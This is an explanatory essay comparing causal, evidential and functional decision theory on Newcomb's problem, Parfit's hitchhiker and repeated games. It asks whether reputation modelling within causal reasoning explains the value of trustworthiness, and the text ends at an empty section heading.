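# Does dealing with other agents require a new decision theory, or only causal reasoning with a good model of reputation?

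## The question and the ideas it rests on

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. In the simplest problems she faces only nature, as when she decides whether to carry an umbrella and her choice has no effect on the rain. Other agents make the problem harder because they remember what she did, form a view of her character, guess what she will do next, and treat her accordingly. An agent whom others trust often does better over the years than one who takes every short-term gain. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the standard theory of rational choice fully explains the value of being trusted.

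Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *Newcomblike problems are the norm* (2014) that most dealings between people are Newcomblike problems, on which causal decision theory (CDT) fails. CDT tells an agent to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. By a Newcomblike problem he meant, roughly, a choice whose payoff depends on a prediction of that choice, or on a similar agent's choice, when the act does not cause that prediction or that other choice. A reader replied in the comments that an agent who deals with others does need to reason well about dispositions and reputations, but that this takes a better world model, not a new theory. A world model is the agent's beliefs about the current situation and what each act would cause, including how others would respond.

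### Expected utility and two ways to work it out

A utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who thinks studying for an exam is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and concludes that he shouldn't study. His mistake is to treat his chance of passing as fixed when studying raises it. Suppose that passing has a utility of 100, that the effort of studying subtracts 10, and that studying raises his chance of passing from 0.4 to 0.8. Studying then has an expected utility of 70, compared with 40 for not studying.

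The probabilities, then, must depend on the act. Decision theorists part company over what sort of dependence counts. For a follower of CDT it is causal, and the expected utility of an act *a* is a sum over the possible outcomes *o*:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

The expression do(a) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. The agent begins with a map of what causes what. To assess an act, she imagines setting it directly, works out how everything it causes would change, and leaves everything else as it was. For example, someone who reads a low barometer should expect a storm, but someone who pushes the needle down with a finger has no new reason to expect one, because the needle does not cause the weather. The conditional probability P(storm | needle low) is high, while P(storm | do(needle low)) is the chance of a storm on any day.

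The formula sets no limit on how far ahead the outcomes reach. If cheating a supplier today means that every supplier will want cash in advance for the next ten years, that effect belongs in the sum. The agent also has to supply her own account of what causes what. The philosopher David Lewis made this explicit in his version of CDT. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, Lewis's agent spreads her probabilities over "dependency hypotheses", each a full account of how the things she cares about do and do not depend causally on what she does now. Two agents who both follow CDT may therefore do opposite things because one of them understands her neighbours better. The reader who answered Soares was relying on this latitude.

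Evidential decision theory (EDT) replaces causal decision theory's P(o | do(a)) with the plain conditional probability P(o | a), so the agent chooses the act with the highest expected value given that she chooses it. The two theories usually agree, since an act that causes an outcome is also evidence for it. They disagree when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the example of a choice between picking up a $1 bill and a $100 bill. If we learn that a sensible person took the $1, we may infer that she had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby buying $1 bills for $1,000. It does not follow that she would have done well to take the $1 without such a reason. Causal theorists conclude that rational agents should aim at good results rather than signs of them. As Wolfgang Schwarz points out in his textbook chapter *Evidential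 and Causal Decision Theory*, this view has the awkward consequence that a rational agent sometimes chooses an undesirable act when a more desirable one is available.

### Three cases in which nothing follows

Most of the debate concerns three cases. In each, the agent is in a one-shot interaction, which has no effect on her later dealings with anyone. Nobody will hear what she did, and she will not meet the other party again. Such interactions are rare in real life, but they let us compare the theories when future dealings play no part. If a bad act would harm the agent's future dealings enough, she should avoid it even under CDT, so the theories agree.

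In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The agent's payoffs are as follows, and the other player's are symmetric.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Agent defects** | 5 | 1 |

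Let *p* be the probability that the other player cooperates. A follower of CDT cannot influence the other player's choice, so she uses the same *p* for both of her options. Her expected payoff is 3*p* if she cooperates and 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 4*p*, if she defects. Defecting is better by 1 + *p*, which is at least 1 for any *p*. Two such players therefore both defect and get 1 each, when they would have gotten 3 each if both had cooperated.

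An agent who follows EDT also defects against a stranger whose choice is unconnected to hers. The theories recommend different choices when the players are psychological twins who know that they think alike. If the twin makes the same choice as the agent with probability *q*, then under EDT cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting is worth 5(1 − *q*) + *q*, so the agent should cooperate when *q* is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. The causal agent still defects, because the two are in separate rooms and her choice does not affect her twin's.

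Newcomb's problem has the same structure, with a predictor in place of the twin. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already put the million in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise has left it empty. The predictor is gone by the time the agent chooses.

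A causal agent reasons that the contents are already settled. If *p* is the probability that the opaque box is full, taking it alone is worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000 more, so she takes both. An evidential agent treats her choice as evidence about the contents. If the predictor is 99 per cent accurate, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. She therefore takes one box, and usually gets the $1,000,000. With these payoffs, she would do the same for any predictor that is more than 50.05 per cent accurate. Philosophers have not settled which agent is right. In a 2020 survey that Wikipedia's article *Newcomb's problem* cites, 39.0 per cent of professional philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 31.2 per cent favoured taking one.

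The hitchhiker case comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A traveller's car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and he flags down the only other driver, a stranger. He has no money with him but promises her a large reward if she takes him home. He is also "transparent", meaning that a blush or a tone of voice always gives him away when he lies. He knows that he never does anything he believes will be worse for himself. Once he is home, paying the reward would be worse for him, so he knows that he would not pay. The driver can tell that his promise is insincere and leaves him there for the night.

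Parfit argues that the traveller in the desert cannot simply decide to keep his promise, even though deciding so would get him home, because a person cannot decide to do what he knows he will not do. If the traveller can make that decision, then he is not, after all, someone who never acts against his own interest.

In a later version by Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in the AI Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the traveller is close to dying of thirst. The driver is perfectly selfish and very good at reading faces, so she will help only if she expects to be paid. Yudkowsky and Soares use a fare of $1,000, payable from a cash machine in town, and value the rescue at $1,000,000 to the traveller. Their driver detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy.

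A causal agent who has reached town refuses to pay. According to Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, she reasons that nothing she does in the city can put her back in the desert, so paying would only make her $1,000 poorer. An evidential agent also refuses. In Newcomb's problem, her choice was evidence about the hidden contents of the box, but here she already knows that the driver rescued her, so paying would tell her only that she had lost the money. While still in the desert, both agents can foresee that they will refuse, so neither can honestly promise to pay.

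If a free ride to town counts as zero and the driver misjudges 1 in 100 travellers of each kind, a traveller who would pay loses $10,990 on average. He gets the ride 99 times in 100, and most of the loss comes from the one time the driver wrongly disbelieves him. A traveller who would refuse to pay gets the ride once in 100 times and loses $990,000 on average. Here too, the traveller who would pay does better on average even if the driver is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

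### Record, disposition and prediction

Discussions of reputation often fail to distinguish three things that play different causal roles. An agent's *record* is what others have seen her do or heard that she did. Her *disposition* is her tendency to act a certain way in a certain kind of situation. Someone can be disposed to return lost wallets without ever finding one. A *prediction* is another person's belief about what she will do. Reputation, strictly speaking, consists of the predictions others form from her past conduct and from reports of it.

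An agent's record, its disposition and other people's predictions about it can easily differ. A bookkeeper who has kept honest accounts for twenty years while waiting for a sum worth stealing has a spotless record but a bad disposition, and his employer's prediction that he will stay honest is about to prove wrong. A newcomer to a town may be honest but have no record there. Parfit's driver correctly predicts what the traveller will do without knowing anything he has done before.

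The do() operation treats an agent's record and her disposition differently. An act today adds to her record, which changes the predictions people make tomorrow, and a follower of CDT counts both effects. A merchant who refunds an unhappy customer to keep her business is therefore doing ordinary causal reasoning. An agent's disposition, however, causes her act, and it may also cause the blush from which somebody else predicts the act. When she imagines setting the act directly, her disposition and all predictions already made stay the same. The traveller at the cash machine cannot justify paying the way the merchant justifies the refund, since the trust that saved him came before the payment and did not depend on his record.

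Whether the 2014 reply to Soares succeeds, and how far, depends partly on how people decide whom to trust in everyday life. If they judge one another mainly by their records, a causal agent with a good world model will see most of what there is to gain from honesty. Soares thought that people also read a great deal from faces and manner, which the person they are judging does not control.

### The rational act and the agent it pays to be

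The hitchhiker case shows that the kind of person who would refuse to pay does badly. Whether refusing is irrational is a separate question, and much of the literature depends on distinguishing the two.

Parfit considered what he called the Self-interest Theory, on which each person's one supremely rational aim is that his own life go as well as possible. He noticed that someone who pursues this aim may achieve it less well than someone who does not, and that this can happen in two ways. In the first, the person pursues the aim incompetently. A thief who steals whenever he expects to get away with it, but keeps getting caught, would do better to be honest. Parfit set such cases aside because the fault lies in the thief's competence, not the theory. In the second, which includes the stranded traveller, a person may always choose the best act available to him and still suffer for being someone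 who always acts that way.

This contrast matters for the claim that a better world model is enough. Better beliefs about detection and punishment would correct the thief's mistake, but they would not help the traveller at the cash machine, because his beliefs are already true. A better model could help him only earlier, by showing him that he should become a different sort of person before he needs a lift.

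Parfit thought that this advice follows from the Self-interest Theory. Under the theory, the traveller's disposition is the supremely rational one, but he should get rid of it if he can, because a trustworthy disposition would serve him better. Parfit saw no contradiction, because the theory gives each person the aim of a good life, and being rational is not a further aim. If the traveller could have changed his disposition and didn't, his night in the desert is not an objection to the theory, because he didn't follow its advice.

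Causal decision theorists can take the same line on Newcomb's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, but irrational to take only one when the time comes to choose. An agent who takes both has perhaps prepared badly, but her choice is right for her circumstances. Schwarz likewise regards it as uncontroversial that anyone who can bind herself to one box before the prediction should do so. But her later self would then be carrying out a plan rather than making a decision, so the value of binding does not settle what a free agent should choose.

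A story in Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* (2010) illustrates the difference between a disposition worth having and a rational act. Joe acquires a disposition to ignore threats, and Tom, who can see this, stops threatening him. Then Tom has a mental glitch and threatens him anyway. Joe ignores the threat, as he is now disposed to do, and the result is a disastrous explosion. Chappell sees no reason to call Joe's act rational just because the disposition was worth acquiring.

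Yudkowsky and Soares reject this division of labour. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act in advance, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had, without actually doing so. Their rule, functional decision theory, tells an agent to choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts it. The driver can see that a traveller who follows this rule will pay the $1,000 once he is safe in town, and so lets him into the car.

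## The case that concern for the future is enough

A follower of CDT considers how an act will affect her later dealings as well as what it brings her now, like the merchant who refunds an unhappy customer. Defenders of CDT conclude that a causal agent who looks far enough ahead will usually behave much as a trustworthy person would. In *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, Soares noted that people often trace our concern for reputation to repeated dealings in small tribes. He allowed that one could argue CDT handles repeated dealings well enough, though he somewhat disagreed.

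### Honour as an estimate of future cost

The reader who answered Soares in the comments thought that an agent who knows the game will continue would find it useful to think about "honor" and "fairness", and would attach a number to each. The number is her estimate of how much an antisocial act today will hurt her later, and she weighs it against what she stands to gain now. She uses a rough estimate because nobody can trace every consequence of a broken promise over thirty years. She need not care about honour for its own sake. The reader allowed that humans may also desire honour directly, since that could have been an easier way for evolution to produce the same conduct.

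Soares replied that anyone can get CDT to recommend cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma by lowering the value assigned to exploiting a partner. The same trick can produce any recommendation, because one can give the favoured outcome a value of 1 and every other outcome 0. The person who chose those values, rather than CDT, has then worked out which act is right. Soares called this an unsatisfactory hack. He wanted to know what reasoning led to the right values, so that he could build it into the decision procedure.

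His objection is fair when someone has picked the price to get the answer they wanted, but it does not apply to a price estimated from evidence. Suppose a roofer can save $400 by using cheap nails. From what has happened to other roofers in town, she estimates a 10 per cent chance that a customer finds out, which would lose her $6,000 of work. The price of dishonour is $600, so she buys the good nails. If the chance were 5 per cent, the price would be $300 and she would buy the cheap ones, so the estimate does not always favour honesty. She also still values money as she always did. In the formula for expected utility, the $600 comes from the probabilities of what will happen to her business if she uses cheap nails.

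This defence works only while the price matches a real future cost. In a one-shot interaction, an honest estimate of that cost is zero. An agent who kept the price at $600 there because cooperating seemed right would be doing what Soares complained of. If she refuses to cheat when cheating has no future consequences, either she values honour for itself or she is choosing by some rule other than CDT.

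People can also badly misjudge the future consequences of their actions. Soares knew two unreliable people who could not hold down jobs and blamed bad luck. Each believed on every occasion that letting others down was the best available choice. A defender of CDT can say that they greatly underestimated how much being unreliable would harm them, and that better beliefs would correct their behaviour. Soares attributed their trouble to demeanour, since neither could seem reliable while acting unreliably.

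### The shadow of the future

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, we can calculate exactly how much a player loses by defecting. The same two players meet in every round, and neither knows which round will be the last. The payoffs in each round are the same 5, 3, 1 and 0 as in the one-shot game. The discount factor, *d*, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a payoff in the next round counts compared with one now. Impatience and the risk that the relationship will end both lower it. If the players are perfectly patient but have a 10 per cent chance after each round of never meeting again, *d* is 0.9.

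Suppose that the partner cooperates until the agent defects, and from then on always defects. If she always cooperates, she gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² + …, or 3/(1 − d). If she defects now, she gets 5 in this round. Her best reply to his retaliation is to keep defecting, which brings her 1 in each later round. Cooperation is therefore at least as good when

3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d)

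Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, so *d* must be at least 1/2. Below that, no threat can sustain cooperation in every round, because permanent defection is the worst the partner can do to her.

The same result follows from comparing gains with losses. If the agent defects, she gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round. All the later rounds together count *d*/(1 − *d*) times as much as the present one. This weight is 1 when *d* is 1/2 and 9 when *d* is 0.9, so at 0.9 she gains 2 and loses 18 in later payoffs. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, states that, in general, the threat of a permanent return to defection is enough to deter cheating when the immediate gain is at most *d*/(1 − *d*) times the loss in each later round.

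Now suppose the partner discovers each defection only with probability *q*, as a buyer might when a dairy farmer waters the milk. The expected future loss from cheating once is then *q* × 2 × *d*/(1 − *d*). The farmer does best to stay honest when this loss is at least 2, so *q* × *d*/(1 − *d*) must be at least 1. If *d* is 0.9, *q* must be at least 1/9, or about 0.11. The threshold is the same if she plans to keep cheating until she is caught, because she faces the same choice again after each undiscovered fraud.

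| Discount factor | Weight of all later rounds | Chance of discovery needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.01 |

A patient agent therefore has reason to be honest even when she would probably get away with cheating. (This calculation leaves out false alarms, in which the partner punishes an honest player by mistake.) The reasoning is entirely causal. The agent treats the way her partner responds as a fact about the world and asks what each of her acts would cause. For example, defecting today would cause him to defect tomorrow.

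### What patient players can sustain

A threat deters only if the person making it would carry it out, and here the partner would. Once the agent has defected, each player does best to defect from then on if they expect the other to do so. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The economist James Friedman used this threat in 1971 to show that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that is better for all of them than an equilibrium of the one-shot game.

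Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a more general result in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. In any two-player game, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs in which each gets more than the other could hold them to. In their proof, both players respond to a violation by holding each other's payoffs as low as they can for a set number of rounds. With three or more players, the theorem needs a further condition to ensure that the group can reward those who carry out a punishment.

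Economists call this family of results the folk theorem. It shows that cooperation can be in the causal agent's interest without any new rule of choice, but not that she and her partner will cooperate. The course notes *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* point out that permanent defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. If her partner will defect whatever she does, cooperating only lowers her payoff. Two causal agents who expect this of each other will both defect, and each will get 1 every round.

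Unfair arrangements can also be stable. Suppose the partner cooperates in odd rounds and defects in even ones, and will defect forever if the agent ever defects. When *d* is 0.9, an agent who is about to be exploited can expect about 14.2 if she keeps cooperating and 10 if she defects. An agent with a perfect model of her partner will therefore keep cooperating.

Even a small doubt can give a causal agent reason to break out of permanent defection. Suppose both players have been defecting, and she wonders whether cooperating now would lead him to cooperate from then on. She loses 1 by trying, since she gets 0 in that round instead of 1. If it works, she gains 2 in every later round, which is worth 18 when *d* is 0.9. The experiment is worthwhile if she thinks the chance of success is more than about 6 per cent. But if she is certain, perhaps correctly, that he will never respond, she has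 no reason to try.

An agent can use her world model to work out how to do well given how others behave, but the model does not determine which of the many possible patterns of behaviour her community has fallen into. The economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis call this the problem of the "missing choreographer". Wolitzky suggested that larger groups may find it harder to settle on a good equilibrium, but knew of no work on this question for repeated games.

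Because repeated games have so many equilibria, it is also hard to find out whether people cooperate for the reasons the theory supposes. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, showed that almost any observable behaviour over a finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game is consistent with equilibrium. Either ten years of honest dealing between two merchants or ten years of cheating would fit the theory. Evidence that the merchants were considering future consequences would have to come from elsewhere, for instance from whether they become less honest when cheating is less likely to be discovered.

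### Dealing with strangers

Many dealings are with people we will never meet again, so a victim often cannot retaliate, but other people may do it for him. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite the medieval Maghribi traders and their overseas agents as a community that enforced cooperation among its members. Exclusion is a powerful threat in a small group whose members can see one another's actions accurately.

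Michihiro Kandori showed that communities can in theory sustain cooperation with very little information. Suppose the people in a town meet in random pairs and do not know whom they are dealing with. Everyone cooperates until someone defects against them, and then defects against everybody. If one person cheats, her victim cheats the next person he meets, and the number of defectors at first roughly doubles each round. In a town of 1,000, more than half of the people would be defecting after about ten rounds, and the original cheat would suffer too. If she is patient enough, this prospect deters her from cheating.

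Cooperation in such a town is fragile. Wolitzky describes work with Takuo Sugaya in which each person has some small, fixed chance of being someone who always defects. In a large enough population, cooperation among anonymous players then breaks down almost completely, however patient they are. When there are already a few habitual cheats, one more makes hardly any difference to what everyone else experiences, so no one has much reason not to become one. Recognising one another does not help if any two people meet only rarely, but cooperation becomes possible again under fairly mild conditions if people who meet can tell each other what they think of everyone else in town.

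Gossip gives each person a record that strangers can consult. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), Kandori proved a folk theorem for communities whose members carry a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, that the community systematically revises based on their conduct. Seller ratings on eBay are a modern example. According to Wolitzky, a large literature documents that such ratings work in practice. However, when buyers and sellers rated each other, sellers often retaliated against bad ratings, and in 2008 eBay moved to a system in which only sellers receive them. On many platforms, a cheat can also return under a new name, so ruining her reputation at worst puts her back in the position of a newcomer.

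Biologists call the same mechanism indirect reciprocity, in which a person who helps someone is later helped by a third party. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, modelled a population in which a donor can give a recipient a benefit *b* at a smaller cost *c* to herself. Helping raises the donor's public score by one point and refusing lowers it by one. They found that cooperation can last only if the probability *q* of knowing a partner's score is greater than c/b. To simplify, suppose that a donor who refuses to help loses one later favour, provided that the person who could have done the favour knows about the refusal. Refusing saves her *c* now but loses her q × b later on average, so she does better by helping when q × b is greater than *c*. If a favour costs $10 to do and is worth $50 to receive, people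 must know one another's records more than 20 per cent of the time.

In one simulation by Nowak and Sigmund, 100 players had an average of 2.5 encounters each per generation and left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. After 166 generations, every player helped anyone whose score was zero or better. With mutations added, however, cooperation came and went in endless cycles. Players who helped only those with good scores gave way to players who helped everyone, and defectors then flourished until discriminating players drove them out.

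The simulated players inherited their strategies rather than reasoning about them, so the simulations show which strategies succeed but provide little evidence about how anyone decides. The cycles are still a problem for the claim that a causal agent will generally look trustworthy. In a community where people help everyone, a bad reputation has no consequences, so a causal agent with an accurate model of the community would stop helping.

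Another weakness of this kind of scoring is that a player loses a point for refusing to help a known cheat, just as she would for refusing a decent person. If she cares about her score, she has a reason to help the cheat, and then nobody punishes him. Under more discerning social norms, she can refuse without harming her reputation. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, worked out which norms of this type are stable by calculating how much a good reputation is worth.

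In their model, everyone has either a good or a bad reputation, which everyone else knows. The value of a good reputation is how much more a player who has one can expect to gain over the long run than a player with a bad one. It depends on how much more help players with good reputations receive, how much more they give up to help others, and how long a reputation lasts. In the simplest case, people help those with good reputations and refuse the rest, and a player's new reputation does not depend on her old one. A good reputation is then worth exactly the benefit of one favour, *b*.

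A donor should help when the increase in her chance of a good name, multiplied by the value of that name (*b*), is greater than what she gives up by helping (*c*). If the community misjudges 10 per cent of acts, helping a person in good standing raises her chance of a good name from 10 to 90 per cent, so she should help if 0.8 × *b* is greater than *c*. Under some norms, the effect reverses when the recipient has a bad name, and she protects her own name by refusing.

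This is the price of honour that the 2014 commenter had in mind, with the reasoning Soares had asked to see. Glynatsi and colleagues derived it from how people treat one another, without assuming that helping is the right choice. In some communities, the price is lower than the cost of helping. But they took the norm as given. One person in their model cannot change how the community judges her acts, just as one player in a repeated game cannot choose the equilibrium.

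### A hitchhiker with a reputation to lose

The traveller in the hitchhiker case may have reason to pay once he has something to lose. Suppose he runs a business in town and would lose $30,000 in future custom if people heard he had cheated the woman who saved his life. At the cash machine, he compares the $1,000 fare with $30,000 multiplied by the chance of exposure. If that chance is 5 per cent, refusing to pay has an expected future cost of $1,500, so he pays. He keeps the money if the chance is below about 3.3 per cent.

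Suppose the driver in the desert knows all this. If the chance of exposure is 5 per cent, she can see that he will pay, so she takes him to town. He has secured the rescue by causal reasoning alone, without a special rule or any concern for honour. If the chance is 2 per cent, she can see that he will not pay, so she drives on. He loses a rescue worth $1,000,000 to him because the expected cost of cheating her is $400 too low to make him pay.

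The traveller can still bargain. With a 2 per cent chance of exposure, he would keep a promise to pay anything less than $600, so a driver willing to take $500 would rescue him. His reputation limits how much he can credibly promise, regardless of how much he needs the ride. Small debts to neighbours are often well below that limit. The traveller is in trouble because his need is very large and his stake in the driver's good opinion is small.

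A similar limit applies to lending. Wolitzky describes a study by Dean Karlan and colleagues of informal loans in two shantytown communities in Lima, Peru. In their model, the most a person can credibly promise to repay is the value of the relationships he would lose by defaulting. If he borrows through a chain of mutual friends, the weakest relationship in the chain sets the limit. The researchers estimated the value of each relationship from how much time people spent together, then checked whether it predicted who borrowed from whom. They found that indirect links mattered about as much as direct ones, and that the importance of a chain depended largely on its weakest link. These findings support the view that people lend on the basis of what a borrower would lose by defaulting, and that an outsider can estimate that loss without first looking at the loans. They do not show how the borrowers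 themselves reason when repayment falls due.

A far-sighted traveller would also try to raise the chance of exposure before the driver decides. He could give her his business card and the name of his bank manager, a simple form of commitment. If that raised the chance from 2 to 5 per cent, he would get his ride.

Defenders of CDT can add that cases with so little at stake afterwards are uncommon. The abstract of the talk *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?* argues more generally that realistic cases in which the rival decision rules disagree are rare, and that we can often deal with them by changing some other part of the problem's description. Adding the traveller's business in town to the story is one such change. It is a good reply when the business exists, but it does not help a traveller who has no such ties.

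A more accurate world model can even leave the hitchhiker worse off. Suppose the true chance of being exposed for not paying is 2 per cent, but he believes it is 5 per cent and will still believe that in town. He would then pay, and the driver can see this, so he gets home. If someone corrects his mistake before she arrives, he would no longer pay, and she leaves him in the desert.

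## How reputation works when the end is known or conduct is hidden

The threat of permanent defection keeps patient players cooperating only while they expect another round. Many dealings have a known end, such as a tenant's lease or a builder's last job before he retires. Suppose two players face the same prisoner's dilemma as before, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and both know it will last exactly ten rounds.

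A CDT agent defects in round ten because no rounds come after it. In round nine, she has a reason to cooperate only if that would make her partner more likely to cooperate in round ten. He is also a CDT agent and will defect in round ten whatever she does, so she defects in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, so both players defect in every round. Game theorists call this argument backward induction. The players get 10 points each, but would have received 30 each by cooperating throughout.

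Making the agents more patient or the game longer does not produce cooperation. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, point out that every Nash equilibrium leads to constant defection for any finite number of rounds. But the argument requires common knowledge that both players are causal agents, meaning that each knows the other is one, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end.

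### The chain-store paradox

*The Chain Store Paradox* (Selten, 1974) applies backward induction to a firm that wants to look tough. A chain store has branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If he does, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. The payoffs below follow the version in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982), with convenient numbers filled in.

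| | Rival | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival stays out** | 0 | 2 |
| **Rival enters, chain shares** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Rival enters, chain fights** | −0.5 | −1 |

In the twentieth town, the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market, and the last rival enters because he can foresee this. A fight in the nineteenth town would not change his mind, so the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so all 20 rivals enter and the chain gets nothing. Common sense suggests instead that the chain should fight the first few rivals to frighten off the rest. Selten found this disagreement between the argument and plausible behaviour disturbing, and he thought that explaining what people do in such games would take a theory of limited rationality.

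### A small doubt about the other player

Kreps and Wilson kept the assumption that the players are rational but made the rivals unsure of the chain's payoffs. The chain might be tough, meaning that its owner enjoys price wars or has costs low enough to profit from them. Suppose the rivals think there is a 10 per cent chance of this, and that otherwise it is an ordinary chain with the payoffs in the table. Every rival sees what happened in earlier towns.

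A tough chain always fights, so a chain that shares even once proves that it is ordinary. Selten's argument then applies to all the remaining towns, and every later rival enters. If an ordinary chain has many towns left, sharing saves it 1 now but loses it 2 in almost every later town. It would therefore fight, and the rivals stay away because they can work this out.

Let *n* be the number of towns left, including the present one, *p* the rival's belief that the chain is tough, and *b* what he gains if he enters and the chain shares. He stays out if *p* is above b^n and enters if it is below. If *p* is above b^(n−1), even the ordinary chain would certainly fight, so he stays out. If *p* is lower, the ordinary chain sometimes fights, just often enough that a fight would raise the next rival's belief to b^(n−1). By Bayes' rule, the overall chance of a fight is then p/b^(n−1). Entering brings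 him *b* if the chain shares and *b* − 1 if it fights, so his expected gain is b − p/b^(n−1), which is positive only when *p* is below b^n.

If *b* is 1/2, the belief needed to keep a rival out is about 6 per cent with four towns left, 12.5 per cent with three, 25 per cent with two and 50 per cent in the last town. A belief of 10 per cent therefore deters the first 17 of the 20 rivals. Nobody challenges the chain in those towns, so the rivals learn nothing and their belief stays at 10 per cent.

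The eighteenth rival enters. An ordinary chain would fight him with probability 1/3, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the chain is tough, so the overall chance of a fight is 40 per cent. He gains 0.1 on average by entering. If the chain fights, the next rival's belief that it is tough rises from 10 to 25 per cent, which leaves that rival indifferent between entering and staying out.

An ordinary chain earns 2 in each of the first 17 towns, or 34 in total, without fighting anyone, and averages nothing in the last three. Even if rivals initially saw only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the chain was tough, the first 11 would stay out. Kreps and Wilson also showed that play must go this way in any equilibrium where threats are credible and fighting never makes rivals think the chain is less tough. The chain still needs some patience, because with these payoffs an ordinary chain with a discount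 factor below 1/3 would give in to the first rival who entered.

The same device can sustain trust. Kreps and colleagues supposed that one player in a finite prisoner's dilemma thinks there is a small chance that her partner always plays tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying her previous move. If the partner is really an ordinary causal agent and makes a move that tit-for-tat would not, she learns that he is not a tit-for-tat player, and both defect from then on. His loss from this grows with the number of rounds left, while his gain from one defection does not.

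With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a 10 per cent chance of tit-for-tat, their proof implies that he copies tit-for-tat whenever more than 62 rounds remain. In a game of 1,000 rounds, he does so for at least the first 938. With a 1 per cent chance, the threshold rises to 602 remaining rounds. These bounds are cautious, and defection might well start much later. She may still defect now and then, but there is a limit on the number of rounds in which either of them defects, and it doesn't depend on the length of the game.

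Whether cooperation can arise depends on what the players suspect about each other, as well as how strongly they suspect it. Suppose a player suspects only that her opponent enjoys mutual cooperation for its own sake, and everyone knows that she would rather exploit him. Then both defect in every round. If each player has this suspicion about the other, cooperation until near the end becomes an equilibrium, but constant defection remains one.

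### What is left when others know how an agent reasons

The ordinary chain would fight because a fight in one town causes rivals in later towns to stay away. The tit-for-tat imitator cooperates for a similar reason. Neither needs a new decision rule, but both would do badly with a world model that left out what other people suspect about them. These results extend the 2014 reply to Soares by showing that a causal agent can behave well even when the end is known.

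The benefit depends, however, on other people being unsure whether she is a causal agent with ordinary payoffs. In these models, her reputation is the probability they assign to her being something else. The chain earns 34 when its rivals put that probability at 10 per cent and nothing when they all know the truth. It therefore has a strong incentive to keep its reasoning private, which Parfit's traveller cannot do.

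Knowledge has to be very thorough to undermine reputation. Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with observing that the chain can deter its rivals even if they all know it is ordinary, provided they are unsure whether the others know. Kreps and colleagues describe a similar case in which a player knows that her partner is only pretending to be a tit-for-tat player, but he is not sure that she knows. He keeps up the pretence, hoping to deceive her, and she acts as if deceived because she gains from it too. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that players can also cooperate in a finite game if its length falls even slightly short of being common knowledge.

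Kreps and Wilson considered common knowledge of payoffs a very strong assumption for any real application. They are surely right about people, since nobody's motives are that plain to everyone. The assumption is less far-fetched for agents whose code others can read.

Even if everybody knows that an agent reasons causally, she can still cooperate when the end of the game is unknown and her partner will punish her for defecting. This works without him mistaking her for another type of agent. If the end of a repeated prisoner's dilemma is also common knowledge, she has no reason to cooperate and defects from the first round. In that game, she would give up some of her payoff to be a different type, just as the hitchhiker would.

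Soares complained that anyone can make CDT recommend cooperation by choosing suitable payoffs. Kreps and Wilson similarly suspected that a theorist using their own method could derive any behaviour she wished by choosing the small doubt cleverly enough, and game theory gave her no basis for choosing one doubt over another. A real agent cannot choose the doubt and has to find out what other people actually suspect. They have little reason to suspect her of being unusually tough or loyal unless some such people exist.

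### What patience guarantees

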